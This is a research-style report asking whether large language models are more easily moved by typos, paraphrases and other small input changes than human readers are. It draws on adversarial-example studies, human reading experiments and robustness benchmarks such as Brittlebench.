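# Are large language models more easily moved by small input changes than people are?

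## What the question asks and where it came from

A large language model is a computer program that continues text by computing how probable each possible next word or piece of a word is. People ask these models questions in ordinary writing, which contains misspellings and stray spaces. Human readers ignore most of these flaws, but a model sometimes changes its answer because of one. One explanation is that models learn to encode language differently from how people do. Another is that the original answer was only slightly more probable than the alternatives, so almost any change to the input could alter it. How much to trust a model's answers depends on which explanation is right, and researchers need different evidence for each.

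### From a typo to an answer

Someone who reads "Is a foal a youneg horse?" will answer yes, whether or not they notice the typo. A language model receives the question as tokens rather than letters. Tokens are words or pieces of words from a fixed list, and a separate program, the tokenizer, cuts the text into them. *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors* (2025) uses this misspelling as an example. The tokenizer encodes "young" as one token but splits "youneg" into "you" and "neg", so the model receives a pronoun and a fragment instead of the adjective.

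The model then looks up a list of numbers for each token, and a stack of layers updates these lists one layer after another, mixing in information from the surrounding text. The list for one token at one layer is a hidden state. After the last layer, the model converts the hidden state of the final token into a probability for every token that could come next. It adds one token to the text and repeats the procedure. As Chen, Gong and colleagues (2024), in *AI Safety Landscape for Large Language Models*, set out, the probability of a whole sequence of tokens is the product of these steps:

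P(y) = P(y₁) × P(y₂ | y₁) × … × P(y_T | y₁, …, y_T₋₁)

For the question about the foal, one step settles the matter: either "yes" or "no" gets the higher probability.

Any information the model has extracted about the horse's age must be in the hidden states. The way they encode information about the input is called the model's representation of it, and the same word is used for how a person's mind or brain encodes what the person reads. The split into "you" and "neg" changes the numbers that enter the first layer, but the damage need not last. *From Tokens to Words* (2024) found that later layers can often restore a whole word from its pieces, though less reliably when the word is misspelt.

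### Images that misled networks

The comparison between people and networks began with image classifiers, which are networks that assign a picture to one of a fixed set of classes. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) searched for the smallest change to a picture's pixels that would make a network assign it to a different class. The search succeeded for every picture they tried in every network they studied, and the altered pictures were hard to tell from the originals. One well-known network labelled a series of altered photographs "ostrich". Szegedy and colleagues gave the name "adversarial examples" to inputs that someone has altered by searching for the change that most misleads a model.

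How a change is chosen matters much more than how large it is. On handwritten digits, with pixel values between 0 and 1, Szegedy and colleagues added random noise with a standard deviation of 1, which made the digits hardly readable. A classifier still got 51% of them right. Changes found by searching for misclassifications, with a standard deviation of about 0.06, reduced accuracy to 0%. Many of the altered pictures also misled networks with other designs or other training data, so an accident of one training run could not explain the errors.

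Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) offered an explanation in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. The simplest classifier multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds up the results to get a score. If each of n pixels changes by a small amount ε in the direction that raises the score, and the weights have an average size of m, the score rises by ε × m × n. With ε = 0.01 and m = 0.1, the score rises by 1 for a picture of 1,000 pixels and by 100 for a picture of 100,000 pixels, although no pixel changes by more than 0.01. Random noise pushes some terms up and others down, so they mostly cancel, which fits the result with the noisy digits.

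Deep networks are more complicated than this, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they behave linearly enough for the same method to work. A one-step attack based on this idea made one network misclassify 89.4% of altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6% in the wrong answers. They concluded that classifiers with excellent test scores had failed to learn "the true underlying concepts". But when they also trained the same kind of network on altered images, it misclassified only 17.9% of them, so at least part of the weakness depended on the training.

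### The experiment with labels that look wrong

If a network is not using the concepts people use, what is it using? Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, found a way to test one answer. They define a feature as any function f that turns a picture x into a number, for instance a measure of how furry the object looks. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if it agrees with the label on average:

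E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0

The feature is also robust if the agreement survives when an adversary picks the most harmful small change δ for each picture:

E[min over δ of y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0

A non-robust feature predicts the right answer on unaltered pictures, but a tiny change that is meaningless to people can reverse its prediction.

The experiment ran as follows.

1. The researchers trained an ordinary classifier on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures in ten classes.
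2. For each training picture they picked a new class, either at random or by a fixed rule. Under a fixed rule every dog might become a cat.
3. They searched for a tiny change that made the classifier assign the picture to the new class.
4. They gave the altered picture the new label. A person looking at the result sees an ordinary dog with the label "cat".
5. They trained a second classifier on these mislabelled-looking pictures and nothing else.
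6. They tested the second classifier on ordinary, unaltered pictures with correct labels.

They repeated the procedure with a restricted version of ImageNet, a larger collection of photographs. These are the accuracies on the ordinary test pictures:

| What the classifier trained on | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original pictures, original labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered pictures, new labels at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
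| Altered pictures, new labels by fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10. The fixed-rule result is the lower one but more informative, because everything a person can see in that training set points to the wrong class. A classifier that had learned to call dog shapes "cat" would mislabel the dogs in the test set and do worse than guessing. Yet the fixed-rule classifier got 43.7% right. Only the patterns from the search linked the training pictures to their new labels in a way that could help on the test, so those patterns must also occur in ordinary pictures of cats and predict the class there.

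On this evidence, an adversarial example need not be a sign of malfunction. Training rewards accuracy, so it does not favour ears and tails over equally predictive patterns that people don't notice. People decide which changes count as small, and nothing in this training makes the classifier follow their standard. In a companion experiment, Ilyas and colleagues rebuilt the training pictures to keep mainly the features that an attack-resistant network relied on. A classifier trained in the ordinary way on these pictures resisted attacks fairly well, so part of the cause lies in the data.

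Ilyas and colleagues allow for other causes of adversarial examples, and cite Preetum Nakkiran, who constructed some that do not exploit non-robust features at all. They also cite Gabriel Goh's finding that a little visible information leaks into the random-label version, although that kind of leakage would lower the fixed-rule score and so cannot explain that score. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions the word "useful", because a pattern that helps in one kind of training may not help in others, and proposes testing usefulness across several kinds. The patterns may also be less alien than they look. *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) averaged the changes that different networks produced for the same picture. This removed much of the noise and revealed features that people could identify.

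### How far such images move people

If the changes contain something people can recognise, they might also influence what people see. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) tested this on 38 people in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*. They added a layer to each of ten networks that blurs the picture roughly as the eye does, then searched for changes that misled all ten. Participants saw each picture for about 63 milliseconds, followed by a masking pattern, and chose between two classes such as cat and dog. No pixel value changed by more than 32 on a scale of 0 to 255. People could notice changes of this size, but given time they would still call the picture the same thing.

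Any disturbance could make a briefly shown picture harder to recognise, so as a control the researchers turned the same change upside down before adding it. This kept the amount of disturbance the same but destroyed its fit with the picture. The upside-down version altered the predictions of two test networks on fewer than 1.5% of pictures. In the cat-and-dog task, 29 of 35 people were less accurate on the adversarial pictures than on the clean ones, and 22 of 35 were less accurate than on the upside-down control. In another condition, neither available answer was right. For example, people might see an aeroplane altered towards "dog" and have to say cat or dog. They chose the targeted class more often than expected by chance.

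In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) report an error rate 4 to 9 percentage points higher than on the control pictures. That corresponds to a Cohen's d of 0.66, or about two thirds of a standard deviation. The figures appear to come from the same experiment, since the numbers of participants match.

They then removed the time limit and made the changes much smaller, between 2 and 16 steps. In three experiments with nearly 400 people each, participants saw two altered copies of one photograph side by side and said which looked more like a named class. In one experiment, they might see two copies of an omelette photograph and be asked which looked more like a cat. People picked the copy that the networks favoured more often than the 50% expected by chance, by 3 to 5 percentage points in one experiment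 and 5 to 7 in the other two. With a change of 2 steps, participants in the omelette experiment picked that copy on 52% of trials (d = 0.18), while a network that had not been used to produce the changes picked it on 85.3%.

These experiments were designed to detect a weak influence. Both copies show the same omelette, so the visible content cannot decide the choice. When people had to classify a single altered picture, they made few mistakes even at 16 steps. Earlier work with more obvious manipulations points the same way. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* (Zhou and Firestone, 2019) found some agreement between people and machines on images made to mislead machines, though critics cited by Veerabadran and colleagues consider that agreement weak and dependent on the choice of images. People seem to respond in the same direction as networks, but so much less that the response rarely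 changes what they call the picture.

### What "small" can mean for text

Image researchers can state the size of a change as a number, such as 2 steps per pixel. Text has no such scale because letters don't vary by degrees, and a reader who looks can see every edit. Anwar, Saparov and colleagues (2024) argue in *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* that robustness to attacks is harder to study in language models than in computer vision because neither what an attacker may change nor what the attacker wants has a clear formal definition.

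The number of characters changed is a poor measure of how much a change should matter. Replacing one letter turns "The drug is now approved" into "The drug is not approved", which reverses the right answer to a question about the drug's approval. Adding one letter, as in "The drug is noww approved", doesn't change the meaning. Reordering four answer options moves dozens of characters but leaves the question the same.

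A "small" change here means an edit that readers ignore because it alters neither the correct answer nor what they need to reach it. Papers usually use the term "meaning-preserving perturbation", and *On the Trustworthiness of Generative Foundation Models* (2025) gives typos and synonyms as typical cases. The condition about what readers need rules out edits such as replacing "young" with "juvenescent", which keeps the meaning but would make many people stumble over the question too. A small change can still be visible. Elsayed and colleagues point out that even for images, the definition of an adversarial example never required the change to be imperceptible, only that it cause a mistake.

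The image results may not carry over directly to text, for two reasons. First, most flaws in everyday writing are ordinary noise, not edits chosen to do the most damage, and the two can have very different effects. In the digits experiment, accuracy was 51% under heavy noise but 0% under a tiny change chosen to cause errors. Second, a faint change to a picture is also a faint change to the numbers that enter the network, but swapping one token for two others replaces entire lists of numbers. An edit that is negligible to a reader can therefore be a large change to the first layer's input.

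### Three claims that are easy to confuse

People who say that models are "more sensitive" than humans may mean any of these:

- Models' answers change more often than people's after the same small change.
- Models' internal states change more than people's do.
- Models rely on features that people do not use.

Evidence for one of these claims is often quoted as if it settled the others. The experiment with mislabelled-looking pictures supports the claim about features, but only for image classifiers. Separate evidence is needed to show whether language models rely on comparable patterns in text. Anwar and colleagues note that neural networks are "in no way constrained to use human-like concepts", so they may use features unfamiliar to people, but this doesn't establish that a given wrong answer came from one. People and networks could also respond unequally while using the same features.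 Veerabadran and colleagues suggest that both are sensitive to the same subtle statistics of natural images. If so, the gap between 52% and 85.3% could reflect how much weight each gives them.

Whether an answer changes is not a reliable measure of how much a model's internal state changed, because it also depends on how close the model was to switching answers. Suppose a model computes a score for each yes-or-no question and answers "yes" when the score is above 0 and "no" when it is below. The value 0 is the decision boundary, and the distance from it is the margin. If a typo lowers the score on one question from 0.1 to −0.1, the answer flips. If a typo lowers the score on another question from 2.0 to 0.5, the answer stays "yes", even though the score moved seven and a half times as far.

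Suppose we could measure a person's leaning towards yes or no on the same scale, and a typo moves both the person and the model by 0.2 towards the opposite answer. If the person starts at 2.0 and the model at 0.1, only the model changes its answer. An observer who counts flipped answers would call the model more sensitive, although the typo moved both equally and the model was just less sure to begin with.

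Large internal changes can also leave the score untouched. If a hidden state consists of two numbers and the score depends only on the first, an edit that moves the second from 0 to 5 changes the hidden state a lot without changing the answer. Whether the answer changes depends on how far the hidden state moves in the direction that affects the score, compared with the margin.

Recent work on language models treats these quantities separately. *Harnessing non-adversarial robustness in large language models* (2026) lists margins among the traditional determinants of robustness and adds another critical factor, a shift in the average statistics of a model's internal features. *Quantifying and Mitigating Korean Jamo-Level Typographical Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2026) found that Korean typos consistently lower accuracy, but it treats their effect inside the model as an open question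 to be tested separately. If typos merely pushed a model into its usual state for a wrong answer, the hidden states should resemble those for clean questions the model already gets wrong. If typos have an effect of their own, the hidden states should shift in a way that can't be explained by whether the answers are right or wrong.

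## Choosing changes that human readers ignore

A test of how much small changes affect a model's answers must use changes that really are small. An edit that looks trivial can still alter the question. The model is then right to change its answer, but a careless test will count that as an error.

### One question, altered eight ways

The table applies eight common edits to the question "Which month comes after April?", which has the options (A) June, (B) May and (C) March. It also shows how each kind of edit can go wrong.

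| Change | Altered version | How this kind of edit can alter the meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Typo | Which month comes aftr April? | The slip can produce another word: "form" becomes "from" |
| Spacing | Which month comes afterApril? | A lost space can do the same: "a part" becomes "apart" |
| Capitals | which month comes after april? | "US" becomes "us", and the month "May" becomes the verb "may" |
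| Punctuation | Which month comes after April | Without its point, "1.5" becomes "15" |
| Synonym | Which month follows April? | Few synonyms are exact: a "doctor" need not be a "physician" |
| Paraphrase | April comes before which month? | The roles can get swapped: "April comes after which month?" |
| Order of options | (A) May, (B) March, (C) June | An option such as "both A and B" now refers to different answers |
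| Added irrelevant sentence | Anna's birthday is in April. Which month comes after April? | The addition can contain a fact that bears on the answer |

Researchers need thousands of altered questions, so they usually have a program make the edits and specify what it must not change. In *Should We Type or Talk to LLM Agents?*, Hu, Segura and colleagues (2026) built seventeen edits that imitate typing errors and dictated speech. The typing errors never change numbers, and the answer options and formatting instructions stay as they were. *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) also protects numbers, both as digits and as words. Numbers need this protection because a reader can work out that "papper" should be "paper" but can't tell that "20 sheets" used to be "30 sheets".

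A typo that produces a real word can still be harmless if the rest of the sentence reveals the mistake. In one of their edits, Hu and colleagues replace words with others that sound alike, so that Miguel uses "2 pads of paper a weak". Readers will know that the word should be "week" because "weak" makes no sense there. In the earlier example, where "now approved" became "not approved", both versions make sense, so nothing prompts the reader to look for an error.

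Hu and colleagues classify reordering the options in a multiple-choice question as a change of meaning, because the letter of the correct answer changes. Under this report's definition, it is a small change as long as the answer key is updated to match.

### What jumbled letters cost a reader

In the early 2000s, a text circulated online claiming that research at Cambridge had shown that the order of letters in a word doesn't matter if the first and last stay in place. There was no such research. A page from the MRC Cognition and Brain Sciences Unit, which studies reading in Cambridge, gives a counterexample. The phrase "Arcdocnig to racreesh at Cragdimbe Utinsivery" follows the supposed rule but is hard to read.

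In *Raeding wrods with jubmled lettres*, Rayner, White and colleagues (2006) measured how much jumbled letters hinder reading. Thirty students read eighty sentences while an eye tracker recorded where they looked. In the altered sentences, every content word longer than four letters had two neighbouring letters swapped, which affected about 40% of the words.

| Letters swapped | Example | Words per minute | Slowdown | Fixations that went back in the text |
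|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | could not solve the problem | 255 | – | 15.0% |
| Inside the word | cuold not slove the probelm | 227 | 11% | 17.6% |
| At the end | coudl not sloev the problme | 189 | 26% | 17.5% |
| At the beginning | oculd not oslve the rpoblem | 163 | 36% | 21.5% |

The students answered comprehension questions with high accuracy, yet half of them said there were a few words they had not understood. People can evidently follow a sentence well enough to answer a question about it while missing a word, but this does not help them with a question that depends on that word.

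Replacing letters disrupts reading much more than swapping them. Rayner and colleagues cite a 1975 experiment in which reading time doubled when "problem" appeared as "pncblem", even though this edit, like a swap, changes two letters. Reading took four times as long when dissimilar letters replaced those at the beginning of words. Comprehension also suffered, except when the new letters were inside the word and looked like the old ones.

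People read text without spaces about 40 to 70% more slowly, according to earlier findings cited in *Reading without spaces* (Mirault, Snell and Grainger, 2019). Mirault and colleagues showed 32 people French sentences with and without spaces, and asked after each whether a given word had appeared in it. Accuracy was 98.47% with spaces and 89.75% without. Swapped letters added 67 milliseconds to the time people spent looking at a word in spaced text, and 83 in unspaced text. Readers may ignore two changes separately but not together, so a test that combines typos with missing spaces has to check the combination.

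Age makes little difference to whether people understand jumbled words. Warrington, McGowan and colleagues (2019) report in *Effects of Adult Aging on Letter Position Coding in Reading* that swapped letters slowed both 20 young adults and 20 people aged 65 or over, but both groups showed normal comprehension. The researchers made the task easier by avoiding swaps that produce another word, as when "calm" becomes "clam", and by warning participants that letters might be out of order.

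People can understand text with typos, but reading it usually takes them more effort. That effort doesn't matter when comparing answers, because a person who reads slowly and then answers correctly has not been moved by the typo. It matters for claims about internal states, because readers' extra backward glances mean that something in their processing changed even though their answers mostly did not. If a typo shifts a model's hidden states but not its answer, that alone doesn't show that the model differs from people.

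### How readers work out what was meant

People recover from errors by combining what is on the page with what a writer would plausibly want to say. Gibson, Bergen and Piantadosi (2013) describe this in *Rational integration of noisy evidence and prior semantic expectations in sentence interpretation* as an application of Bayes' rule:

P(intended | read) ∝ P(intended) × P(read | intended)

The first factor on the right is the probability that someone would want to say a particular sentence. The second is the probability that errors would turn that sentence into the one on the page. Readers should take the intended sentence to be the one with the highest product.

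To test this, the researchers showed people implausible sentences and asked questions to find out how they had read them. For example, after "The mother gave the candle the daughter", they asked whether the daughter received something. People who take the sentence literally say no, and those who mentally put "to" before "the daughter" say yes.

Gibson (2016) reports in the slides of a talk, *Language processing over a noisy channel*, that people took an implausible sentence literally 56.1% of the time if inserting or deleting one word would make it sensible, and 93.4% of the time if it needed two such changes. For example, "The ball kicked the girl" needs two insertions, "was" and "by". People were also more likely to assume that the writer had left out a word than added one. They took the sentence literally 46.0% of the time when the repair was to restore a word, and 66.1% when it was to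 remove one.

The surrounding sentences can change how people read a sentence. When half of the filler sentences around the test items contained errors, literal readings of the one-edit sentences fell from 56.1% to 42.7%. When a larger share of the sentences was implausible, literal readings rose to 72.6%, although that version of the experiment was also twice as long, which may have affected the result. Anyone who tests altered questions on people should therefore consider what else those people see. A volunteer who works through fifty damaged questions in a row learns to expect damage, while a model that receives one question at a time has no earlier questions to adapt to.

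Readers can sensibly correct some errors in more than one way. Qian and Levy (2026), in *Comprehenders' Error Correction Mechanisms Are Finely Calibrated to Language Production Statistics*, asked 99 people to correct sentences such as "The gift for the kids are hidden under the bed". The writer may have meant "gifts" or "is". Both are reasonably likely here, whereas "The rug under the chairs are handmade" almost certainly concerns one rug. People's corrections depended on how plausible each meaning was and on how often writers make each kind of error. An edit as small as changing "is" to "are" can therefore leave the number of gifts unclear. This would matter little if the next question were where the gift is hidden, but a lot if it were how many gifts there are.

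*Constraints on Exchange Edits During Noisy‐Channel Inference* describes a dispute over whether non-literal readings arise because people misread the sentence or because they understand it correctly but go wrong when they answer the question. The paper's more useful point for choosing test items is that people often make mistakes with flawless sentences too. When asked who did what in "The dog was bitten by the man", they often answer that the dog bit the man. People's answers to an altered question are therefore hard to interpret without their answers to the original.

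### Wording that moves people too

The edits so far have damaged the text in ways that readers can repair. But people do respond to some edits that leave every word correctly spelt and, in theory, don't change the meaning. Donald Rugg published the classic survey experiment on this in 1941. When interviewers asked Americans whether the United States should allow public speeches against democracy, 62% said it should not. When they asked a comparable group whether it should forbid such speeches, only 46% said it should. Forbidding something means not allowing it, so the two questions are logically the same, but the results differ by 16 percentage points.

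Answer order also affects people, who often favour early options when they read a list and late ones when they hear it. Framing, or describing the same facts differently, can change their choices too. For example, an operation tends to sound better when the doctor quotes the survival rate rather than the death rate.

These effects mean we can't assume that every paraphrase is a small change. People also answer differently when "forbid" replaces "allow", so a model's answers would have to shift more than people's to show that it is more easily moved. Rewording a question of opinion doesn't fit the definition of a small change either, because there is no correct answer to preserve.

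Reordering the options is safer with factual questions, but it can still change people's answers. Someone who knows the months will choose May wherever it appears in the list, but someone who is guessing has only a slight preference among the options and may just take the first one. A test of option order should therefore record how many people could answer the original question, because we can expect only those who knew the answer to ignore the order.

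### Asking people whether the meaning survived

Many of the altered texts used in research come from attack programs, which try edits until a model changes its answer. This search favors edits that change the meaning of the text, since that is one of the easiest ways to change the answer. When Boxin Wang and colleagues built the test collection *Adversarial GLUE* in 2021, they found that around 90% of the examples from existing attacks either altered the meaning or misled human annotators as well. One could learn very little about a model from its error rate on such examples if they were left unfiltered.

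*A Context-Aware Approach for Textual Adversarial Attack* (2022) presents an attack with a much better record. Volunteers labelled 200 altered news items and 200 altered sentence pairs that had fooled a model. They gave the original label to 77% of the news items and 84% of the pairs. The paper treats this as a success, but the volunteers disagreed with the "correct" label on the other 23% and 16%, which would still count as the model's mistakes. Some of those labels may have been doubtful before the attack, which is a reason to have people label the originals too. The altered texts had high similarity scores, 0.86 and 0.89, so a high score doesn't guarantee that people will give the altered text the same label as the original.

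Asking judges whether two sentences are similar is also a poor way to check that an edit preserves meaning. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (2020) points out that people may call two sentences similar because they differ by only a few words, even if those words reverse the meaning. The paper recommends asking judges to rate from 1 to 5 how strongly they agree that the meaning is preserved, and accepting an edit only if the average rating reaches a threshold fixed in advance.

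A more direct check is to have people do the task. *Is BERT Really Robust?* (2019), which presents an attack on several text classifiers, had judges classify a mix of original and altered sentences, then compared the labels for the two versions. This catches edits that keep the general sense but lose the one detail that decides the answer. The check was small, with 100 sentences per task and two judges for each, and two people can easily misread a sentence in the same way.

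With several judges, it's worth measuring whether they agree more than they would by luck. The usual statistic is Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two judges each mark 90 of 100 edits as harmless and give the same verdict on 86. If they had assigned those verdicts at random, they would have agreed on about 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of the edits, so κ is only (0.86 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.22. The judges were meant to find the edits that are not harmless, but of the 10 that each judge picked out, only 3 were the same.

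Whether an edit looks natural is separate from whether it preserves the meaning. *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (2023) covers both, in a survey of 378 people who assessed over 3,000 texts, including the output of nine attacks. Participants recognised 60.3% of the attacked texts as altered by a computer and correctly identified 52.38% of the changed words. Noticeable edits can still be used, but results from texts that look tampered with may not apply to the errors that users really make.

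Typing errors can look more natural if a program bases them on the keyboard layout, for instance by replacing a letter with its neighbour. Zhao and colleagues asked people to judge 15 sentences with such errors and 15 with random ones. On average, English speakers found 10.0 of the keyboard-based sentences natural and 4.8 of the random ones, though Arabic speakers saw no clear difference. This supports using keyboard-based errors to imitate ordinary typing mistakes, but it doesn't establish that a reader could still answer a question containing them, especially as some of the sentences had very high rates of typos.

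More recent work often uses a language model to do the checking. Hu and colleagues had a model rewrite questions as dictated speech or as compressed text, and then judge whether each rewrite still had the same meaning. It passed between 73% and 94% of the rewrites, depending on their type, and compressed text had the lowest pass rate. Compression reduced the tested models' accuracy by 24.1% in relative terms across all rewrites, but by 14.9% across those that had passed.

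Even the filtered set contained errors. The researchers read 20 cases in which the judge had passed a chatty spoken rewrite and a model had answered the original correctly but the rewrite wrongly. In 3 of them, the rewrite had changed the meaning. The rate among all passed rewrites is probably lower, because questions whose meaning has changed are likely to be overrepresented among wrong answers. Still, a model that judges its own rewrites may well miss the same distinctions it missed when writing them. Its verdict is useful for removing bad rewrites before people check the rest.

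### A rule for accepting or rejecting a change

An altered question can go into a test of sensitivity if it passes these checks:

1. The question has a correct answer, and someone who has not seen the original reaches that answer from the altered version.
2. Readers see only one sensible way to repair any error. If they could repair it into a question with a different answer, reject it.
3. Judges who see both versions agree that the meaning is preserved, with an average of, say, at least 4 out of 5, and they agree with each other clearly more than chance would produce.
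4. Separate groups of people answer the original and the altered version under the same conditions, and the altered version does not lower their accuracy by more than a margin chosen beforehand.

The fourth check takes more people than one might think. If 100 people answer each version of a question and about 95% get it right, chance alone can easily produce a gap of 6 percentage points between the versions. A sample this size is enough to catch a single question that an edit has ruined. But to show that a whole kind of edit, such as swapping inner letters, lowers people's accuracy by less than a point or two, researchers have to pool the answers to many questions.

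Researchers should record reading time separately. If people have unlimited time, a slowdown is no reason to reject an edit, but under a time limit it can lead to wrong answers. Researchers must also sort the edits before testing the model on any of the questions, because it is hard to judge impartially which edits changed the meaning after learning which ones changed the model's answer.

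## Measuring how much a model's answers change

Researchers can ask a model both the original questions and altered versions that people would answer the same way, then compare its answers. The comparison may be inaccurate if the model answers the same question differently on different runs, or if the program that marks the answers rejects a correct one because of its form.

### The procedure

1. Choose the questions, the instructions that go with them and the method of marking, and keep all three fixed.
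2. Make several versions of each question, each with one kind of change.
3. Give the model the unaltered questions at least twice, and count how many answers change anyway.
4. Give it the altered versions under the same settings.
5. For each kind of change, compare the accuracy with that on the originals, and count the answers that went from right to wrong and from wrong to right.

Researchers can easily skip the third step, because they can seemingly switch off a model's randomness. Normally a program draws each token at random according to the model's probabilities, so replies vary. With "greedy decoding" it always takes the most probable token, so the reply should be the same every time. Yet when Hu and colleagues ran the same questions twice with greedy decoding, 7.5% of the answers flipped between right and wrong. They attribute this to how the computer groups questions into batches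 and to the varying order in which it adds numbers. These cause tiny differences in the results, which can change which token is chosen when two have almost equal probabilities. If a typo flips 9% of the answers in such a set-up, most of those flips would probably have happened without the typo.

The fifth step requires two counts because accuracy alone hides changes that cancel out. Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 questions right. When typos are added, it gets 6 of those 80 wrong but 4 of the other 20 right. Its accuracy falls by only 2 points, although 10 answers switched between right and wrong. That count excludes any question where the model changed from one wrong answer to another.

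Some replies have no answer key, such as a letter or a treatment recommendation. Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2024), in *Quantifying perturbation impacts for large language models*, propose a test for these. They collect several replies to the original prompt and several to the altered one, and compute how similar in meaning any two replies are. Pairs of replies to the original show how much the model varies by itself. Pairs that combine one reply to each prompt show that variation plus any effect of the change. The size of the effect, ω, is the distance between these two sets of similarities. To find out whether chance could have produced it, they shuffle the similarities between the sets many times and count how often the distance is at least as large as the real one:

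p = P(ω after shuffling ≥ ω observed)

Shuffling the replies themselves would be safer, because each reply appears in many pairs, which makes the similarities dependent on each other. A low p-value shows only that the replies changed, and readers still have to decide whether the change matters.

### What Brittlebench tests

*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) applied fifteen kinds of change to eight benchmarks, or standard sets of test questions. Six are multiple-choice: MMLU (academic and professional subjects), ARC (school science), GPQA (graduate-level science), MathQA (mathematics), LogiQA (logical reasoning) and TruthfulQA (common misconceptions). The other two, GSM8K (school maths problems) and HumanEval (short computer programs), ask for a written solution.

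The changes fall into four groups:

- **Words:** typos, missing function words such as "of", spaces around punctuation, runs of extra spaces, merged words and split words.
- **Padding:** five quotation marks, spaces or line breaks at the beginning and end of the prompt.
- **Added text:** a role for the model to play, an emotional appeal or an explanatory paraphrase.
- **Paraphrases:** a language model rewrote the question with different vocabulary, with a different sentence structure, or freely.

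Some of these changes are large. By default, each word had a 50% chance of getting a typo, far more than in most people's typing, so the typo results apply to badly damaged text rather than text with occasional slips.

Romanou and colleagues checked whether the questions still had the same answers after the four riskiest changes: typos, missing function words, merged words and split words. Splitting "greater than", for instance, can damage the logic of a question. OpenAI's GPT-5 judged 2,400 pairs of original and altered questions and found a problem in five. Three experts also labelled a smaller sample, and they agreed with one another on 89% of the pairs and with GPT-5 on 94%.

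These figures are reassuring but a little odd. If GPT-5 passed almost every edit and people disagreed with it on 6% of the pairs, people must mostly have rejected edits that GPT-5 had passed, unless the sample they checked contained more bad edits. The judges also saw the original next to the altered version, which makes a damaged word easy to recognise, so the check doesn't show that someone who saw only the altered question could answer it.

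### The brittleness score

A model's results vary for two reasons. Some questions are harder for it than others, and it may get the same question right in one version but wrong in another. Romanou and colleagues separate the two. Let Y be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, D the question and P the version. Then

Var(Y) = Var_D(E_P[Y | D]) + E_D[Var_P(Y | D)]

The first term on the right is the variance between questions, which measures how much the share of versions the model got right differs from question to question. The second is the average variance within a question. The brittleness score is the second term divided by the total.

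Here is the calculation for four questions in four versions each:

| Question | Results | Share right | Variance within the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 1, 1, 1, 0 | 0.75 | 0.1875 |

When each result is 0 or 1, the variance is the share right times the share wrong. The model got 9 of the 16 versions right, so the total variance is 0.5625 × 0.4375, or 0.246. The average of the last column is 0.109. The brittleness score is therefore 0.109 / 0.246, or 44%, and the remaining 56% comes from differences in difficulty among questions 1 to 4.

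The score is easy to misread because it is a share of the variance, not the rate at which answers change. Suppose a better model gets all four versions right on three questions and three of the four right on the last. It makes one mistake in sixteen answers, but its brittleness score is 80%, because the total variance is small and most of it is between versions of the same question. When two models differ a lot in accuracy, the one with the higher score may well change its answers less often.

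Randomness also raises the brittleness score. If a model gets a question right with probability a, two identical runs differ in correctness with probability 2a(1 − a), which is twice the within-question variance. Hu and colleagues found that 7.5% of answers flipped on unaltered questions, which corresponds to a within-question variance of 0.0375. Their models got about 61% of the questions right, which gives a total variance of about 0.238. Repeating the unaltered questions would therefore give a brittleness score of about 16%. Romanou and colleagues ran each version only once, so they describe their figure as an upper bound on what the changes themselves cause. They add that a harsher set of changes would raise every model's score, so it makes sense to compare scores only within the same set.

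The score was around 50% for most of the open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, and above 25% for the two commercial models. On MMLU and GPQA, more than half the variance arose within questions. Romanou and colleagues suggest that many models now have about the same knowledge of this material, which leaves robustness as the main difference between them. That is plausible for MMLU. GPQA is much harder, and guessing may play a part there, because a model that guesses can easily pick a different option in each version.

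### Results for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5

The table shows the average drop in accuracy, in percentage points, that each change caused for the two commercial models, GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, across the six multiple-choice benchmarks. A minus sign means accuracy rose. On the original questions, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 78.6% and GPT-5 scored 74.0%.

| Change | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5 |
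|---|---|---|
| Typos | 4.3 | 9.3 |
| Missing function words | 4.6 | 8.3 |
| Spaces around punctuation | 0.2 | 3.7 |
| Runs of extra spaces | 6.5 | 4.5 |
| Merged words | 1.9 | 3.8 |
| Split words | 1.9 | 3.6 |
| Padding with quotation marks | 1.9 | 0.8 |
| Padding with spaces | −1.5 | −0.8 |
| Padding with line breaks | −1.0 | 0.1 |
| Role to play | 1.0 | 4.0 |
| Emotional appeal | 0.6 | 4.1 |
| Explanatory paraphrase | 1.6 | 4.8 |
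| Different vocabulary | 0.1 | 4.8 |
| Different sentence structure | 0.4 | 5.7 |
| Free paraphrase | −0.1 | 4.6 |

Romanou and colleagues' main table shows larger losses because it includes only the change that caused the largest loss in each group. For changes to words, it lists losses of 6.5 points for Claude Opus 4.5 and 9.3 for GPT-5. The average losses across all six changes in that group are 3.2 and 5.5 points.

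GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, a setting that reduces how much the model works through a problem before answering, so these figures probably understate what it can do. Its losses also varied surprisingly little with the kind of change. Paraphrases lowered its score about as much as split words or an emotional appeal did, though they hardly affected Claude Opus 4.5. Such even losses may partly have another cause, such as replies that the marking program could not read, but the published results aren't enough to tell.

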